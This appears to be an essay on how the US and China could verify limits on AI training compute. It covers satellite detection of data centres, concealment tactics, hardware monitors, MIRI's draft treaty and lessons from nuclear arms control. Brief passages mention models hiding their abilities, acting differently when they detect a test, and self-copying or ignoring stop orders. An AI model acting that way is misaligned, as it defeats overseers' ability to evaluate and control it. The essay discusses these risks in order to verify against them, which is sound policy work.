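Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 megawatts. The secret site would therefore use about 30 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 25,000 American homes. Nearly all of this power turns into heat, and the cooling equipment is visible from above. A building of 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 such chips, but it would need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with many of them would stand out. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones.

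A government could disguise the building's purpose more easily than it could hide the building, by putting the chips inside an ordinary data centre, a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine. The world has several hundred to more than a thousand ordinary data centres above 10 megawatts, and smelters and cryptocurrency mines also use a lot of power around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its sites, nobody can rule out a hidden one with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips. The chip inventory might then reveal that chips were missing, but only if it was nearly complete, because 30,000 chips are 0.15 percent of the world's stock.

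A cheat could also run fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take about 290 days and draw only 10 megawatts, the level at which satellite detection becomes unreliable. A declared data centre with 300,000 chips, by contrast, could finish in under ten days, perhaps before diplomats had arranged a visit, so it would need permanent monitoring.

### Checking what known chips do

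Inspectors at a declared site could count the chips, look for hidden cables and install sealed cameras. The surest and crudest method is to confirm that the chips have no power. This requires no trust in software, but it also prevents the owner from running permitted models. Inspectors would see much that a rival would like to know, including the site's security systems. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centres away from secret military equipment.

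A developer could use records of its training runs to prove to a rival country what it did without showing that country the code. Under a scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, the developer's computers would produce short digital fingerprints of the code, data and model during training, and the developer would give the other country only the fingerprints. If that country later asked to check parts of the run, the developer would load the originals into a neutral data centre that both countries had built and guarded. Computers there would confirm that the originals matched the fingerprints, repeat the chosen parts and report only whether the results agreed. If 5 percent of the record was false, repeating 60 randomly chosen parts would expose at least one falsehood about 95 percent of the time.

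A developer could truthfully report one run and hide a second on the same chips. Inspectors must therefore check that the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done in that time, which they could estimate from power meters. Developers might still write code to fool this check. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) cautions that self-reporting can't replace outside oversight.

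Hardware could do some of this checking automatically. Features inside the chip would give the clearest view, and some leading chips already have a secure mode that can prove which program is running. But Chinese officials would have to trust Nvidia's design, and American officials would have to trust Huawei's. Nobody can verify the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods also warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by well-funded states.

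Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap records the data that passes between chips, and a sensor measures their power use. Engineers could attach some versions to existing chips, and both countries could oversee production of the devices in older, less secretive factories. Harack and colleagues think this might take as little as several months of focused effort. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Their caution seems wiser, since a device that works in a laboratory may fail against a government determined to defeat it.

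Engineers have started testing verification devices. Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is testing network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in presenting the field as promising, which makes the published failures especially useful.

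### People who know

A secret site needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work among the methods closest to being ready. Their success depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal those people are. An engineer who told a foreign government about a hidden data centre could go to prison in either country. An agreement would work better if both countries made it legal to report violations to a joint office and protected people who did.

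People are even more important for checking limits on research, because one person can develop a better algorithm on a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared organisations. These methods seriously intrude on privacy, and a government that tracks researchers to enforce an agreement could also use the system to control them.

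### How 30,000 chips become 500

Estimates of how quickly better algorithms weaken a limit on operations vary widely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites figures in which the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The table shows what it would take to match the original model in 96 days on the same kind of chip.

| When the run takes place | Operations needed | Chips | Power |
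|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | 30 megawatts |
| One year later, at 3 times a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| Three years later, at 3 times a year | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| One year later, at 60 times a year | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 500 | 0.5 megawatts |

Even at the slowest rate, satellites can only just detect the site reliably after one year. After three years, it needs only the kind of cooling equipment found on hotels and supermarkets. The governments could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to watch many more buildings.

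A country could also divide the original run among 30 sites with 1,000 chips each. Slow connections between distant sites used to make this impractical, but newer training methods need about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this tactic to splitting a bank deposit to stay below a reporting threshold, and warns that large runs could become undetectable within a decade. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for traffic between the sites, though a skilled government might disguise it.

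Distillation gets around the limit differently, because most of the computing was done, perhaps legally or in another country, to train the powerful model that the developer copies. A separate, lower limit on further training would help with models that a developer modifies, but it would not stop someone from training a new small model on copied answers. Checks on who sends millions of questions to the powerful model would also help, as long as its weights are not public.

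Once someone has trained a dangerous model, verification becomes much harder. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, and no inspector could prove that a country had deleted every copy. Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of dangerous models because controlling them later may be close to impossible.

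### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI, turns this reasoning into a draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Anyone whose chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. At the rate used above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small business could keep its machines without posing much of a threat.

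The draft's limit is 100 times lower than the one in the calculation. A training run of 10²⁴ operations takes 300 chips about 96 days and draws 0.3 megawatts, far too little for satellites to detect. The treaty would therefore have to rely on inventories, informants and intelligence agencies. It would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limit on training. Scher and colleagues think this ban is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If AI systems learn to do the research, monitoring those people will no longer be enough.

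Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up some useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They consider superintelligence controlled by a few a greater danger. Governments that doubt superintelligence is near are unlikely to accept these drawbacks, especially as DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times as much computing as the draft allows. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would be easier to check and more acceptable to industry, but it would permit more powerful models, and nobody knows at what scale models become too dangerous.

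### Chinese work on verification

Chinese scholars are working on the same problem. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), of the Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads, argues that the United States and China should not wait for trust, because Cold War arms control began without it. Dong wants independent tests before a model's release and tamper-evident records of its actions afterwards. Dong also complains that American companies and institutions set the standards for what counts as a dangerous model, and that Washington uses safety language to justify export controls. A verification system designed only in the United States would probably meet the same objection in Beijing.

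A joint design would be easier to defend. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the organisation that hosts IDAIS, has Chinese and Western authors, including Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong. It discusses how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked, and describes three approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. It doesn't claim to offer a finished system. The methods vary in maturity, and the paper calls for more research and testing with public authorities and industry.

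### Which safety research can rivals share?

Joint work on verification could help a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks at four risks: the work might make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival more than one's own side, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a back door. The paper concludes that verification methods and shared safety protocols are easier to work on together than model evaluations or infrastructure such as shared computing clusters.

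This ranking is convincing for a power meter. A better meter doesn't make a model more capable, and the two countries can agree in advance on how precisely it measures. One side might build in a flaw that lets it cheat, but both could publish the design and pay outsiders to find flaws. The ranking is less convincing for features inside a chip, because engineers may have to share details of the chip's design. The category of verification therefore includes some of the safest joint projects and some of the most sensitive.

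Evaluations vary just as much in how safe they are to share. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance, and those methods can also make the model more useful. Bucknall and colleagues mention "think step by step", which started as a prompt and is now part of how some reasoning models work. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may also contain dangerous knowledge. Tests for false or biased answers are much safer to share, but they do little to prevent a catastrophe.

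The Carnegie Endowment (2026) nevertheless considers sharing approaches to testing for dangerous abilities one of the most valuable things US–China talks could achieve. Its examples are the abilities to discover new pathogens and to evade human control. This does not contradict Bucknall and colleagues, who compared the risks of cooperation without trying to measure its benefits. The countries could begin with tests of whether a model obeys an order to stop or copies itself without permission. Researchers in China have already published such tests, so a joint project would reveal little new. For pathogens, officials could compare their safety thresholds and general methods while keeping the test questions secret.

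Keeping some questions secret also makes tests harder to cheat on. But a developer could still submit a weaker model than the one it uses, or a model could hide its abilities. Rivals therefore need verification tools even to trust each other's evaluations, which is another reason to develop the tools first.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons fails

Nuclear arms control shows that enemies can accept intrusive checks. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors watched the other side destroy missiles and kept a permanent presence outside one of its missile factories. China was not a party, but both it and the United States allow international inspectors into their chemical plants, including private ones, under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

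Chips, like nuclear material, are physical, expensive and hard to make. But the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls every year, while the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Deleting a model is also less final than destroying a missile, because a copy may survive on another drive. Unlike a warhead, a model may behave differently during an inspection. Dong notes that this could happen if the model detects a test, and therefore wants continuous checks instead of a single certificate.

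Arms control also shows that countries may not use a right to inspect. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member has ever done so. A proposal published by Uppsala University (2026) attributes this to reluctance to accuse a country with a powerful protector. Under an AI agreement, the accused country might be China or the United States itself. The proposal would therefore have unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically. No government would have to make an accusation, but a great power could still refuse to let the inspectors in.

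*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, recommends starting with bilateral oversight of laboratories while countries prepare a wider institution. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 suggests how to begin. American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site to find out whether their instruments could be used to enforce a limit on the size of tests. The two governments had signed a treaty with that limit in 1974, but it took effect only in 1990, after the experiment had helped them agree on how to check compliance.

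China and the United States could try something similar without first agreeing on a limit. Each could let the other's engineers install power meters and network taps at one civilian data centre. The host would run both declared and secret jobs on harmless models, and the visitors would try to identify the secret ones. The experiment would fit a recommendation by IFP, an American think tank, to use the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures. Neither country would have to slow down or hand over a frontier model, and if the test failed, engineers would learn what they still had to fix.
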